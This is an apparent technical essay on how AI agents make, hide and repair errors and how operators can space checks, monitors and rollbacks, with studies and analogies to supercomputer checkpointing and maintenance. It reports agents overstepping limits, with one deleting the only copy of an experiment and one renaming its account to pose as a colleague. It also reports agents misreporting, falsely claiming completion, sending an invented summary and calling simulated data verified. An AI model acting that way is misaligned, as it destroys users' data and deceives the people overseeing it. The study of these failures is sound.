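Self-repair often begins with feedback from the agent's surroundings. A command fails with an error message, and the agent corrects it. The agent runs the project's tests, one fails, and it goes back to the edit that caused the failure. It may also reopen a file and find that the contents aren't what it had assumed. A test counts as a check only when the operator schedules it, not when the agent decides to run it as part of its work.

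In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field while searching for a flight. It typed "SEA" there, recognised the problem at the next step, and three steps later reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

An agent can also end an error through ordinary progress, without ever acknowledging it. In another of their examples, an agent has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but it keeps switching between the two pages. It eventually selects the right product, which ends the loop, but nothing in the record shows that it noticed the loop.

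### How many errors disappear

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors, to measure how often agents repair errors without a check. It has 986 runs on desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets or working across several applications, and 273 runs on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then verified every annotation. An error counted as repaired from the first step where the recorded evidence met a criterion written for that error. If it came back later, it counted as a new error.

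The agents repaired 659 of the 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (55 percent) and 66 of the 201 in web tasks (33 percent). The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48. The agents typically recognized an error about one step after making it, and most of the variation in repair length came from the correction that followed. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the annotators could not identify any moment when the agent recognized the error.

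The models differed in how many errors they made and how many they repaired. The last column shows the number of unrepaired errors per run.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.9 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
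| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.7 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

On the desktop tasks where all three models made errors, the repair rates were 43.8, 64.4 and 52.7 percent, so easier tasks don't explain Sonnet 4.5's lead over its predecessor. The gap between desktop and web is harder to interpret because the web runs used a different model and agent program. Their records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence to confirm a repair. In both settings, an error counts as unrepaired if the run ends before the agent fixes it, which lowers the measured repair rate for late errors.

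Duan and colleagues also paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. The agent repaired the later error in 76.0 percent of the pairs where both errors were of the same type, but in only 47.5 percent of the others. They suggest that the agent reuses what it learned. A simpler explanation is that some types of error are easy to repair, and an error that the agent has already repaired probably belongs to one of them. To separate the two explanations, they would have to compare these pairs with pairs in which the earlier error went unrepaired. Whatever the cause, an operator can reasonably leave alone another error of a type that the agent has already repaired in the same run.

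Repair rates depend heavily on the type of error. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) used a language model to extract errors from 96 runs in which agents turned design files into working web pages. The agents recovered from 415 of 590 errors, or 70 percent. They repaired 30 of 33 syntax errors and all 11 build errors, whose messages usually point to the fault, but only 1 of 6 configuration errors.

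Gupta and Chandwani credit the agents' recovery from errors to automatic checks built into the tools, which return a diagnosis and the next required action. Their figures give this little support, because the Codex agent received only raw tool output and still recovered from 74 percent of its errors, the highest rate of the three agents. The overall rate is probably high because they counted only errors that left a visible trace, such as a failed tool call, and not wrong assumptions that triggered no message.

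### Repairing an error and finishing the task

Recovery looks much worse in TRAVERSE, where Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake. In software engineering, agents recovered 76 percent of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In terminal tasks, which the paper calls computer use, agents recovered 18 percent of the time when they noticed and 16 percent when they didn't. Pooling the two kinds of task would make noticing look harmful, because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where recovery is rare anyway.

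Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software tasks, tests catch errors that the agent's reasoning has missed and confirm that fixes work, while terminal tasks offer less feedback of this kind. The explanation is plausible, but the terminal tasks may also have been harder, and the data don't separate the two effects. Language models judged whether the agent had noticed its errors, and the team describes its recovery findings as directional.

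Most of the apparent conflict with ReInBench comes from what each study counts. Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired once its local effect is gone, while Rahman and colleagues count a recovery only if the whole task succeeds. ReInBench also records task success, which was 60.0 percent in runs where the agent repaired every error, 18.0 percent where it repaired some, and 20.6 percent where it repaired none. On average, the agent repaired 71.9 percent of the errors in a successful run and 37.8 percent in an unsuccessful one. These figures imply that about 35 percent of all runs with an error completed their task, which is close to TRAVERSE's 30.5 percent.

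A third study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar figure. It examined 1,794 runs on terminal tasks, of which 610 succeeded. In 71 percent of the successful runs, or about 433, the agent had recovered from at least one error. All 1,184 failed runs also contained an error, so about 27 percent of the runs with an error succeeded.

The measured repair rate also depends on what counts as an error. TRAVERSE counts only decisions that lead away from a solution, while ReInBench includes slips that are easier to undo, such as clicking the wrong field or browsing pointlessly for a while. Sampling only failed runs can lower the rate further, because it leaves out every run that a repair had already saved. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents took over from states in their own failed runs and passed only 15.6 percent of the time when they recognised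 the error and 12.2 percent when they didn't.

An operator needs both the local repair rate and the rate of final success. The local repair rate determines how often a check will find a segment clean, so it belongs in the spacing calculation. The rate of final success is how often a run with an error still delivers a good result.

### What self-repair does to the spacing

The fresh-error rate in the twenty-step example is 5 percent. Suppose the agent repairs 55 percent of its errors before the next check. The check then finds an error only if the agent made one and failed to repair it, so the rate that matters is

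0.05 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.0225

The expected cost is (20/m) × (m + 2) / 0.9775^m, which is the earlier formula with the lower rate. The table shows the same calculation for other repair rates, including 33 percent (ReInBench's web tasks) and 66 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop).

| Share of errors repaired before the check | Rate of lasting errors | Cost at spacing 5 | Cost at spacing 10 | Cost at spacing 20 |
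|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 36.2 | 40.1 | 61.4 |
| 33% | 3.35% | 33.2 | 33.7 | 43.5 |
| 55% | 2.25% | 31.4 | 30.1 | 34.7 |
| 66% | 1.7% | 30.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 |

When the agent repairs 55 percent of its errors, the best of these spacings is ten steps rather than five. The switch happens at a repair rate of about 39 percent, which lies between ReInBench's web and desktop figures. The operator doesn't need to know the rate precisely, because staying at five steps when the rate is 55 percent is only 4 percent worse than the best plan. Self-repair also barely changes whether checking is worthwhile. Checks are worthwhile once a wrong result loses the equivalent of more than about 28 steps of work, compared with 25 without self-repair, because self-repair reduces expected losses both with and without checks.

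The calculation leaves out the steps spent on repairs. With checks every ten steps, the agent makes about 0.7 successful repairs per run. At the median of two steps each, these add 1.4 steps per run. With checks every five steps, repairs add 1.2, so the comparison hardly changes. But the slowest repairs took dozens of steps, so the average is probably well above the median. If repairs averaged nine steps, they would cancel the whole reduction from 36.2 to 30.1 steps.

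It also assumes that the agent always finishes a repair before the next check. If a repair takes two steps, an error in the last two steps before a check is still there when the verifier runs. The chance that a segment passes falls to 0.95² × 0.9775^(m−2), and the cost becomes 33.2 at a spacing of five and 31.9 at ten. At both spacings, about one check in twenty rejects work that the agent would have fixed by itself. At a spacing of one or two steps, self-repair doesn't help because the check always comes first, which strengthens the case for wider spacing.

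A subtler mistake is to take the error rate from one study and the repair rate from another. TRAVERSE's error rates leave out slips that didn't lead away from a solution, and many of ReInBench's repaired errors are probably such slips. Cutting TRAVERSE's rates by 55 percent would count some repairs twice. An operator can avoid this by measuring both rates on the same runs, with the same definition of an error.

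### Can one average rate stand for all errors?

The agent tends to repair the errors that do the least harm, such as syntax errors. The errors that ruin runs are quite different. When Zhao and colleagues labelled the cause of the decisive error in each failed run, 58 percent involved information that the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread. The largest single group, at 31 percent, was false premises about the task or the environment. An average repair rate combines these errors with the minor ones.

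Suppose half of the errors in the twenty-step run are slips, which the agent repairs 90 percent of the time, and half are wrong decisions, which it repairs 20 percent of the time. The average repair rate is still 55 percent. If the two kinds are equally likely at every step, using the average gives the correct cost, because a rollback discards the same segment whichever kind caused it.

Planning with the average rate of lasting errors does slightly worse if wrong decisions come early. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7 in failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. If all the errors in the first ten steps are wrong decisions, the rate of lasting errors there is 4 percent, and if all those in the last ten are slips, the rate there is 0.5 percent. With these rates, the best plan checks after steps 5, 10 and 20 and has a cost of 29.8. Using the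 average leads to checks after steps 10 and 20 and a cost of 30.7, which is 3 percent more.

The average fails badly when a rollback can't undo the error or when the error reaches the customer. Let r be the chance that the agent repairs an error and d the damage if it doesn't. The expected damage per error is then

E[(1 − r) × d] = (1 − E[r]) × E[d] − Cov(r, d)

where E denotes the average over errors and Cov the covariance. If the agent mostly repairs the harmless errors, the covariance is negative and the true damage is higher than the product of the averages. Suppose an unrepaired slip costs 1 and an unrepaired wrong decision costs 9. The averages put the damage at 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 per error, but it is really 3.65. An average repair rate is therefore good enough for spacing checks that come with a full rollback, but not for deciding which errors to leave alone.

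### Waiting or intervening

Suppose a monitor reports an error as soon as it happens. The operator can intervene at once, or wait k steps and intervene only if the error is still there. Let I be the cost of intervening, u the work the agent spends on its own repair, r the chance that it finishes the repair within the k steps, and D any lasting damage done in the meantime. Waiting is cheaper on average if

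r × (I − u) > (1 − r) × (k + D)

The left side is the saving when the agent repairs the error, and the right side is the loss when it doesn't. Suppose an intervention takes 7 steps of work (2 for the check and 5 redone), a repair takes 2 steps, and the operator waits 2 steps. If there is no lasting damage, waiting is better when r is above 29 percent. If the error does damage equivalent to 10 steps of work while the operator waits, r must be above 71 percent.

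ReInBench suggests that the desktop agents are close to the lower threshold. They repaired 55 percent of errors, and at least half of those repairs came within two steps, so r is at least 27 percent. Waiting would therefore gain little if the operator applied a single rule to all errors, and the operator needs some way to tell errors apart.

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will fail to repair an error. It takes as input the task and the last five steps up to the error, including any screenshots. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, each make a prediction, and a language model makes a separate one. A formula then weights the classifiers according to the language model's prediction and the model that runs the agent. Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on 238 desktop errors. The table also gives the accuracy of always predicting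 a repair, calculated from the composition of the test set.

| Model | Accuracy if always predicting a repair | ReCoF's accuracy | Unrepaired errors that ReCoF caught | Predictions of "no repair" that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 74% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 77% | 59% | 71% |

ReCoF's macro-F1, which balances precision and recall and weights repaired and unrepaired errors equally, is 73 to 74 percent for all three models. Simply asking a language model scored 69, 73 and 62 percent. ReCoF's advantage is large for Kimi K2.5 and small for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test set contains only 55 and 63 errors for these two models.

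ReCoF's predictions are accurate enough to affect whether the operator should intervene. The agent repairs about 80 percent of the errors that ReCoF predicts it will repair, and about 30 percent of the others. If half of the repairs in each group come within two steps, r is about 40 percent for the first group and 15 percent for the second. The operator should then wait on the first group and intervene on the second if the errors do no lasting damage, but intervene on both if the damage is worth ten steps. However, ReCoF must be given the step that is wrong, so in a live run something else would have to find the error first.

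An operator who waits for the agent to repair an error also needs a limit on the wait. On the desktop, an error that has lasted two steps has at most a 38 percent chance of disappearing without help, down from 55 percent at the start. Zhao and colleagues found that successful repairs took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts took 12, and they recommend a cap on repair effort. Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem accounted for 24 percent of failed runs but 39 percent of the steps wasted after recovery was impossible.

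In these failed runs, a median of only one step passed between the decisive error and the point after which the annotators saw no recovery. The figure comes only from errors that the agent didn't repair, so it doesn't show that waiting is always a mistake. It also covers only recovery by the agent itself. Rolling back to a state before the error can still rescue the run after that point, as long as nothing outside the saved state has changed.

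Intervening makes sense only if it works better than leaving the agent alone, and a low chance of self-repair doesn't establish this, since some errors are hopeless either way. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, estimate two probabilities from the current state: p0, the chance that the run succeeds if it simply continues, and p1, the chance that it succeeds after the intervention. With equal weight on rescued and ruined runs, the value of intervening is

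(1 − p0) × p1 − p0 × (1 − p1) = p1 − p0

Their system makes the agent look at its surroundings again, at most once, when this value and the predicted chances of an error and of failure are all high enough. Otherwise it lets the agent continue and reconsiders a few steps later. They tested it on 75 simulated household tasks, each run once with correct observations and three times with outdated or missing ones. Over the 300 runs, the success rate rose from 70.33 to 73.33 percent, or nine more successes. The system never intervened in a run with correct observations.

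In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 200 points where their monitor had detected a failure, such as a loop or an unsupported claim, and continued the run from each point once with guidance and once without. The agent got past the failure in 33.5 percent of the unaided continuations and 60.5 percent of the guided ones. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and lower in 25, so guidance can also do harm. The unaided rate is below ReInBench's desktop figure, perhaps because the monitor reacts to failures that have already lasted several steps and because the agent ran on a small model.

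Without the unaided continuation for comparison, an operator would attribute the full 60.5 percent to the guidance. *Wink* (2026) reports that coding agents recovered in 90.93 percent of cases after a single automatic correction, but that rate doesn't show how often they would have recovered without the correction.

An agent cannot repair some errors after making them. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and went on to solve its task. For an action like that, D is large from the first step. Neither self-repair nor rolling back the agent's own state can recover the data, so the check has to come before the action.

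## When does an error become visible to a check?

In the serial inspection model, every check has a fixed chance of finding a defect that is already there. With an agent, that chance often depends on how long ago the error happened. A check right after a wrong decision may find nothing wrong, while the same check ten steps later finds the error because a command has failed.

The step where an error enters the run is its root cause, and the step where it first shows is its symptom. In between, the error is latent. Let v(a) be the probability that a check sees an error whose root cause lies a steps back. If the agent made a single error since the last check, m steps ago, and was equally likely to make it at any of those steps, the check finds it with probability

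[v(0) + v(1) + … + v(m − 1)] / m

In the classical models, v(a) is mostly the same for every a. If it is 0.9 and misses are independent, checking twice in a row cuts misses from 10 percent to 1 percent. If errors need time to show, a second check at the same step adds nothing, and the operator has to let the agent continue before checking again.

### Errors that nothing contradicts yet

Many agent errors look consistent with everything around them. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, a command that should have moved the agent into the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page into the wrong directory. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when Git reported that the directory wasn't a repository.

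A wrong value in a form or file can also produce no visible error. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that misread a list of ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies, which is a valid order. Another model created five events in the computer's own calendar instead of the shared web calendar the task named. All five appeared on the screen as they should, but no colleague received an invitation.

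In each case the later steps agreed with the error because the agent had built them on it, so a check that only compares parts of the work with one another can't find it. Hu and colleagues found some evidence of this while preparing their tasks. They recorded the correct value at every step, planted wrong values one at a time, and reran the task to see whether the error was detected. Of 17,857 planted errors, checks on later steps caught 26 percent, the final check caught 5 percent, and a comparison with the outputs and stored data of the correct run caught another 36 percent. The remaining 33 percent went undetected, though some of these were probably harmless. The original checks had mostly tested whether a run was consistent with itself. With neither the comparison nor checks tied to known correct values, the median share of planted errors caught per task was zero.

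A verifier that opened the list and counted the categories would have seen the trophy error immediately, and one terminal command would have shown the wrong directory at step 3. How soon an error becomes visible therefore depends on both the error and what the check covers.

### How long errors stay hidden

Hu and colleagues studied agents that operate desktop applications. They built long tasks by chaining shorter ones, such as finding a figure in an email and then using it in an order, so that a mistake in one part would spread to the next. Six agents attempted these tasks: GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3, and the smaller EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B. The test set draws on 619 of their failed runs, over 100 tasks.

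The team knew the correct value at every step, so it could trace each failure to its root cause, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded. Human annotators verified the root causes. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each recorded history contained exactly one error. The team then replayed the runs and stopped them 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, which produced 2,250 erroneous states.

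The error became explicit before the end of the recording in 602 of the 619 runs. In 78.1 percent of cases, this happened three or more steps after the root cause. The median delay was 17 steps, in runs that averaged about 60. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to reorder the user's usual lunch and failed to open the order history at step 3. The error became explicit at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

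The number of states at each depth also shows how the delays are distributed, because the team used a stopping point only if it came no later than the step where the error became explicit. The second row of the table gives each number as a share of the 602 errors, which is the share that took at least that many steps to surface.

Each agent then took over states from its own failures. It received the recorded history as if it were its own, got no warning, and had up to 100 further steps. Awareness is the share of states in which the agent recognised, within its first three pieces of reasoning, that something had gone wrong earlier. Success is the share in which it completed the whole task in at least one of three tries. The lower rows give awareness and then success, as percentages.

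| Steps after the root cause | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States tested, all agents | 602 | 443 | 373 | 328 | 273 | 231 |
| Errors that took at least this long to surface | 100% | 74% | 62% | 54% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
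| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |

If a check could detect an error only once it was explicit in the record, these delays would cause frequent checks to miss most new errors. At most 22 percent of the errors surfaced within two steps and 26 percent within four. By the formula for v(a), a check every five steps would therefore detect at most 24 percent of the errors made since the previous check.

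That estimate is probably too pessimistic for agents in general. The sample contains only failed runs and only errors that the agent never undid, so it leaves out errors the agent noticed and repaired. In 361 of the 602 runs, the evidence first appeared at the last step, so the delay partly reflects how much of the run was left. The agreement figures for the human annotators (kappa between 0.77 and 0.88) cover whether a run completed its task, not where its error began or surfaced.

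Awareness never exceeded 44.0 percent, and success never exceeded 25.5 percent. Starting ability did not reliably predict either. For example, Kimi-K3 solved 66.9 percent of the original short tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5 percent of the errors in its own failures. Noticing the error raised an agent's pass rate by at most 6.3 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues emphasize that between 20 and 25 steps, awareness rose for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 while success fell. They explain that the agents could see only the last 20 screenshots, so by 25 steps the root cause was out of view, and an agent could notice the consequences without being able to trace them back to it. This explanation is sensible, but the samples are too small to support it, with 69 states for GPT 5.5 and 139 for Claude Opus 4.8 across all six depths. The states at 25 steps also come from a different set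 of errors, those that had stayed hidden that long.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recorded recoveries raised its average awareness from 19.9 to 35.2 percent. Training the same model on a matched amount of successful runs raised it only to 23.6 percent. Full success on these states remained rare, rising from 0.2 to 1.9 percent.

### Evidence that nobody read

When an error is discovered late, the evidence for it may have been in the record all along. This matters to the operator because moving a check to a later step helps only if the evidence didn't exist earlier.

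*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72 percent), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Usually the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

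In 32 of the 68 runs, the contradicting evidence was already there when the error entered. The 95 runs therefore divide as follows.

| First contradicting evidence in the record | Runs | What a check would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Already there when the error entered | 32 | To read the record properly, at any time |
| Appeared later, before the run failed | 36 | To read the record properly, and to come late enough |
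| None before the run failed | 27 | Evidence from outside the record |

The timing of a check matters for the 36 runs in the middle row. For the 32 runs in the first row, a check at the step right after the error would have had all the information it needed, so any failure to catch the error would have been the verifier's. For the 27 runs in the last row, a check that only reads the record would find nothing at any step, so the verifier would have to open a file, repeat a search or ask the user.

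Few of these details are firm. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one, and the team has no figure for agreement with human annotators. For an outside comparison, the team used existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The annotated root cause was within one step of the human label in 59 percent of these runs. It came earlier in 37 runs, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan that the labelled step carried out. The broad finding that evidence often went unused is probably safe, but the split into 32, 36 and 27 could change with a different annotator.

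Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding agents, with human annotators making the final decisions. In the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, the agent was past recovery by about step 12, and the first observable sign came at about step 16. Yet 72 percent of failed runs received some error signal, compared with 74 percent of successful runs. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed ones. The signals didn't necessarily concern the decisive error, so these figures are compatible with long delays before that error became visible, but they show that many agents ignored warnings they received.

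They also tested a monitor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reads the first part of a run and judges whether the run can still succeed. Across 2,659 partial runs, 82 percent of its alarms were correct, but it caught at most 28.8 percent of the doomed runs, and its median warning time before a run became unrecoverable was zero. It caught 18.2 percent when it knew only the task's name. Giving it the full requirements raised that share, mostly by exposing errors that look reasonable unless one knows what the user asked for. The share caught rose from 3 to 22 percent for requirements that the agent had ignored, and from 15 to 32 percent for false assumptions. It barely changed (38 to 42 percent) for errors caused by the environment, which are obvious without the requirements. An operator can therefore detect some errors sooner by giving the verifier the task's requirements.

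### A three-step delay in the twenty-step run

Suppose that in the worked example, where the fresh-error rate is 5 percent, an error becomes visible three steps after the agent makes it, and any check from then on is certain to find it. Assume also that the final check finds every error, because the verifier can compare the finished result with the request.

A check after step 5 can detect errors from steps 1 and 2 but misses those from steps 3, 4 and 5, so the operator saves the state as sound although it contains them. When the check after step 10 finds one of these errors, the operator rolls back to the state saved after step 5, which restores the error. The agent redoes steps 6 to 10, the check fails again, and this repeats until someone gives up.

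With checks every five steps, 37 percent of runs save at least one state with a hidden error before the final check. Each state that has just passed a check contains a hidden error with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent, and there are three such states before the final check. More frequent checks make the problem worse because they save more states before recent errors have had time to become visible.

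The solution is to roll back further. If the agent saves its state after every step, a passed check after step 10 confirms the state after step 7, so the run should return there if the next check fails. The last column of the table gives the expected cost under this rule.

| Spacing | Recent errors an intermediate check can see | Runs stuck when rolling back to the last passed check | Cost without delay | Cost with delay, rolling back far enough |
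|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 44.3 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 25% | 46% | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| 5 | 40% | 37% | 36.2 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 70% | 14% | 40.1 | 43.4 |
| 20 | no intermediate check | 0% | 61.4 | 61.4 |

The delay adds about three and a half steps of work at any check spacing from 2 to 10 steps, so checking every five steps is still the best choice in that range. A run fails about one check on average, and most failures now discard three more steps than before. Moving the first three checks two steps later, to steps 7, 12 and 17, reduces the work from 39.7 to 38.8 steps, because a check after step 5 can reveal errors only from the first two steps.

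An operator who doesn't know how long errors take to become visible can still use failed checks to estimate whether a saved state is corrupt. If the check after step 5 passed and the one after step 10 fails, there is a 63 percent chance that the state saved after step 5 is already corrupt. If the agent redoes the five steps and fails the check again, the chance rises to 95 percent. Retrying from the last passed state is therefore a bad default when errors can be latent, even for one attempt.

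If errors always became visible after three steps, an operator could trust any state three steps later. With delays like those in Hu and colleagues' runs, 38 percent of errors would still be hidden after 25 steps, so an operator could not fully trust any state in a twenty-step run.

Restoring a state saved before the error may also not help if the fault lies outside that state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have sufficed in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 runs they expected the agent to repeat the fault, because it lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. In the remaining four, other agents had already picked up the wrong information. Nobody restarted the runs to test these judgements, and a model that plans again may well plan differently. Still, when agents in these runs responded to a problem, usually by retrying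 or replanning, they never fully removed the error. The typical replan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

### Silent errors in supercomputers

Engineers who run long calculations on supercomputers have the same problem. A flipped bit in memory corrupts a calculation without stopping it, and the program may save several corrupted states before any result looks odd. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) points out that it is then often impossible to know when the error occurred, and therefore which saved state is valid.

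Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, worked out how often to save. Let C be the time one save takes, μ the average time between errors, and T the time from one save to the next. If the machine keeps every saved state and the engineers can tell which one is the last valid one, the best period is approximately

T = √(2Cμ) + C

The average detection delay doesn't appear in this formula. An earlier paper included it, but Aupy and colleagues proved that it doesn't affect the best period. Each error adds the detection time to the total time lost, however often the machine saves. In the twenty-step run, too, the delay adds an amount that hardly depends on the spacing.

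The result changes if the machine can keep only the last k states. With exponentially distributed delays averaging δ, the chance that an error stayed hidden for longer than the saved states reach back is at most

e^(−(k − 1) × T / δ)

In one of their examples, errors come every 8.8 hours on average, detection takes about 18 minutes, a save takes ten minutes, and the machine keeps three saved states. The best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every valid state during a ten-day job is about 1 in 2,600. If a save takes one minute instead of ten, the best interval falls below 35 minutes, the three states reach back a third as far, and the risk rises to one half. To lower the risk to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would have to wait 111 minutes between saves, which would raise the share of time lost to saving and redoing work from under 10 percent to 15 percent.

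For agents, this is a reason to keep old states. An operator who saves the state every five steps and keeps the last three can go back at most 15 steps, and 54 percent of the errors in CUA-Recovery took at least 15 steps to become visible. Storing every state usually takes little space when each one is a text record and some files, but it takes more when each one is a whole virtual machine.

Aupy and colleagues' second model adds a verification immediately before a save, which guarantees that the saved state is valid. The best arrangement often has several verifications per save, or several saves per verification, depending on which takes less time. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach* notes that nobody has a closed formula for the best combination, although a dynamic programming algorithm exists. The guarantee doesn't carry over to agents, because it assumes that a verification reveals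 any error present when it runs, however recent.

The search for a valid state may carry over better to agents. When a check fails after several unverified saves, the machine restores the most recent one, verifies it, and goes further back if it is bad. It can also use binary search, which takes four or five checks for twenty saved states. An agent's verifier may be able to search in these ways once a symptom shows what to look for. After Git reports no repository, it is easy to test each saved state for that fault, although the verifier had no reason to do so at step 5.

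### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollback can't undo an agent's effects on the outside world, such as a sent email. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, GPT 5.5 had to open a project document, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document and instead sent a summary with an invented work plan, collaborators and deadline.

A check just before an irreversible step can miss recent errors because they take time to become visible. In the twenty-step run, such a check can't detect errors from the last three steps, so even after a pass there is a 14 percent chance that the agent acts on a hidden error. The operator can have the agent gather what it needs, do at least three steps of other work, and only then check and send. This reordering takes little extra effort if the task allows it. Otherwise the verifier has to go back to the source itself. In the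 email case, a verifier that looked for the step where the agent opened the document would have found none.

Rolling an agent back past an external action can cause it to repeat that action. Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent may issue the same payment twice. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request so that the receiving service can discard duplicates. After a rollback, a language model rewrites the request and may word it differently, so an identifier computed from the new request may not match the original. The operator therefore needs a log of external actions that survives the rollback.

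The paper's own sample can't show how often this matters, because in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. In a case the paper takes from another collection, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. Instead of looking him up, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", messaged somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's state would have ended the waiting but left the account renamed.

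### Inspection windows in maintenance

Maintenance engineers have a model for planning inspections around this kind of delay. Christer introduced it in 1976 for the upkeep of buildings, and Wenbin Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* sets out the general form. The delay time is the interval between when an inspector could first recognise a defect in a machine and when the machine fails because of it. An inspection can prevent the failure only if it takes place during that interval.

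Suppose that defects appear at a constant rate λ, that an inspection every T units of time removes all recognisable defects, and that F(t) is the probability that a defect leads to failure within time t of becoming recognisable. The expected number of failures between two inspections is then

λ × ∫ F(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

If the delay time is always w, the expected number of failures between inspections is λ × (T − w) when inspections are further apart than w, and zero otherwise. In the first case, inspections prevent a share w/T of the failures. If an agent's errors are visible for four steps before they do lasting harm, a check every five steps would catch 80 percent of them in time, and a check every ten steps would catch 40 percent.

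Timing in this model starts when an inspector could first recognise the defect. A hairline flaw that nobody could find does no harm until it grows, because the machine runs normally. But an agent wastes work from the root cause onwards, so the operator has to include the hidden period, before the error becomes visible, in the work each error wastes, as in the twenty-step run. The hidden period doesn't affect the share of errors caught in time, as long as the agent makes errors at a steady rate and the run is long. It matters a great deal in the last few steps before delivery, when an error may not have time to become visible.

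The window for catching an error depends on what counts as failure. For an agent that can be rolled back, the window stays open until the run delivers its result or does something irreversible. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the median run ended about eleven steps after the median first sign of error, which suggests a window of roughly that length, though the two medians come from separate distributions. If the agent has to recover unaided, the window is much shorter, and the agent may already be unable to recover when the first sign appears.

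The maintenance literature has also stopped assuming that inspections are perfect. Wang models an inspection that finds a recognisable defect with probability r and otherwise leaves it for the next inspection, and reports that almost none of the case studies supported perfect inspection. A model of agent errors should include this probability as well as the delay, since a verifier can miss an error even when the evidence is available, especially if it shares the agent's blind spots.

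The delay time depends on who inspects and how. A driver who never looks under the car gets almost no warning before a rusted exhaust bracket breaks, while a mechanic could have spotted the rust weeks or months earlier. If an operator estimates v(a) from the record of one verifier, such as a test suite that runs at the end of each segment, the same curve may not hold for a person reading the log or for a model that has the user's original files.

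## How much does a verifier built from the same model miss?

A verifier can have all the evidence it needs and still accept wrong work. Production-line models treat the rate of such misses as a fixed property of the inspector. That assumption works for a gauge that measures drilled holes, because the gauge and the drill don't share faults. But an agent's verifier is often another call to the language model that did the work, so whatever misled the worker may mislead the verifier too.

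### Why accuracy is the wrong number

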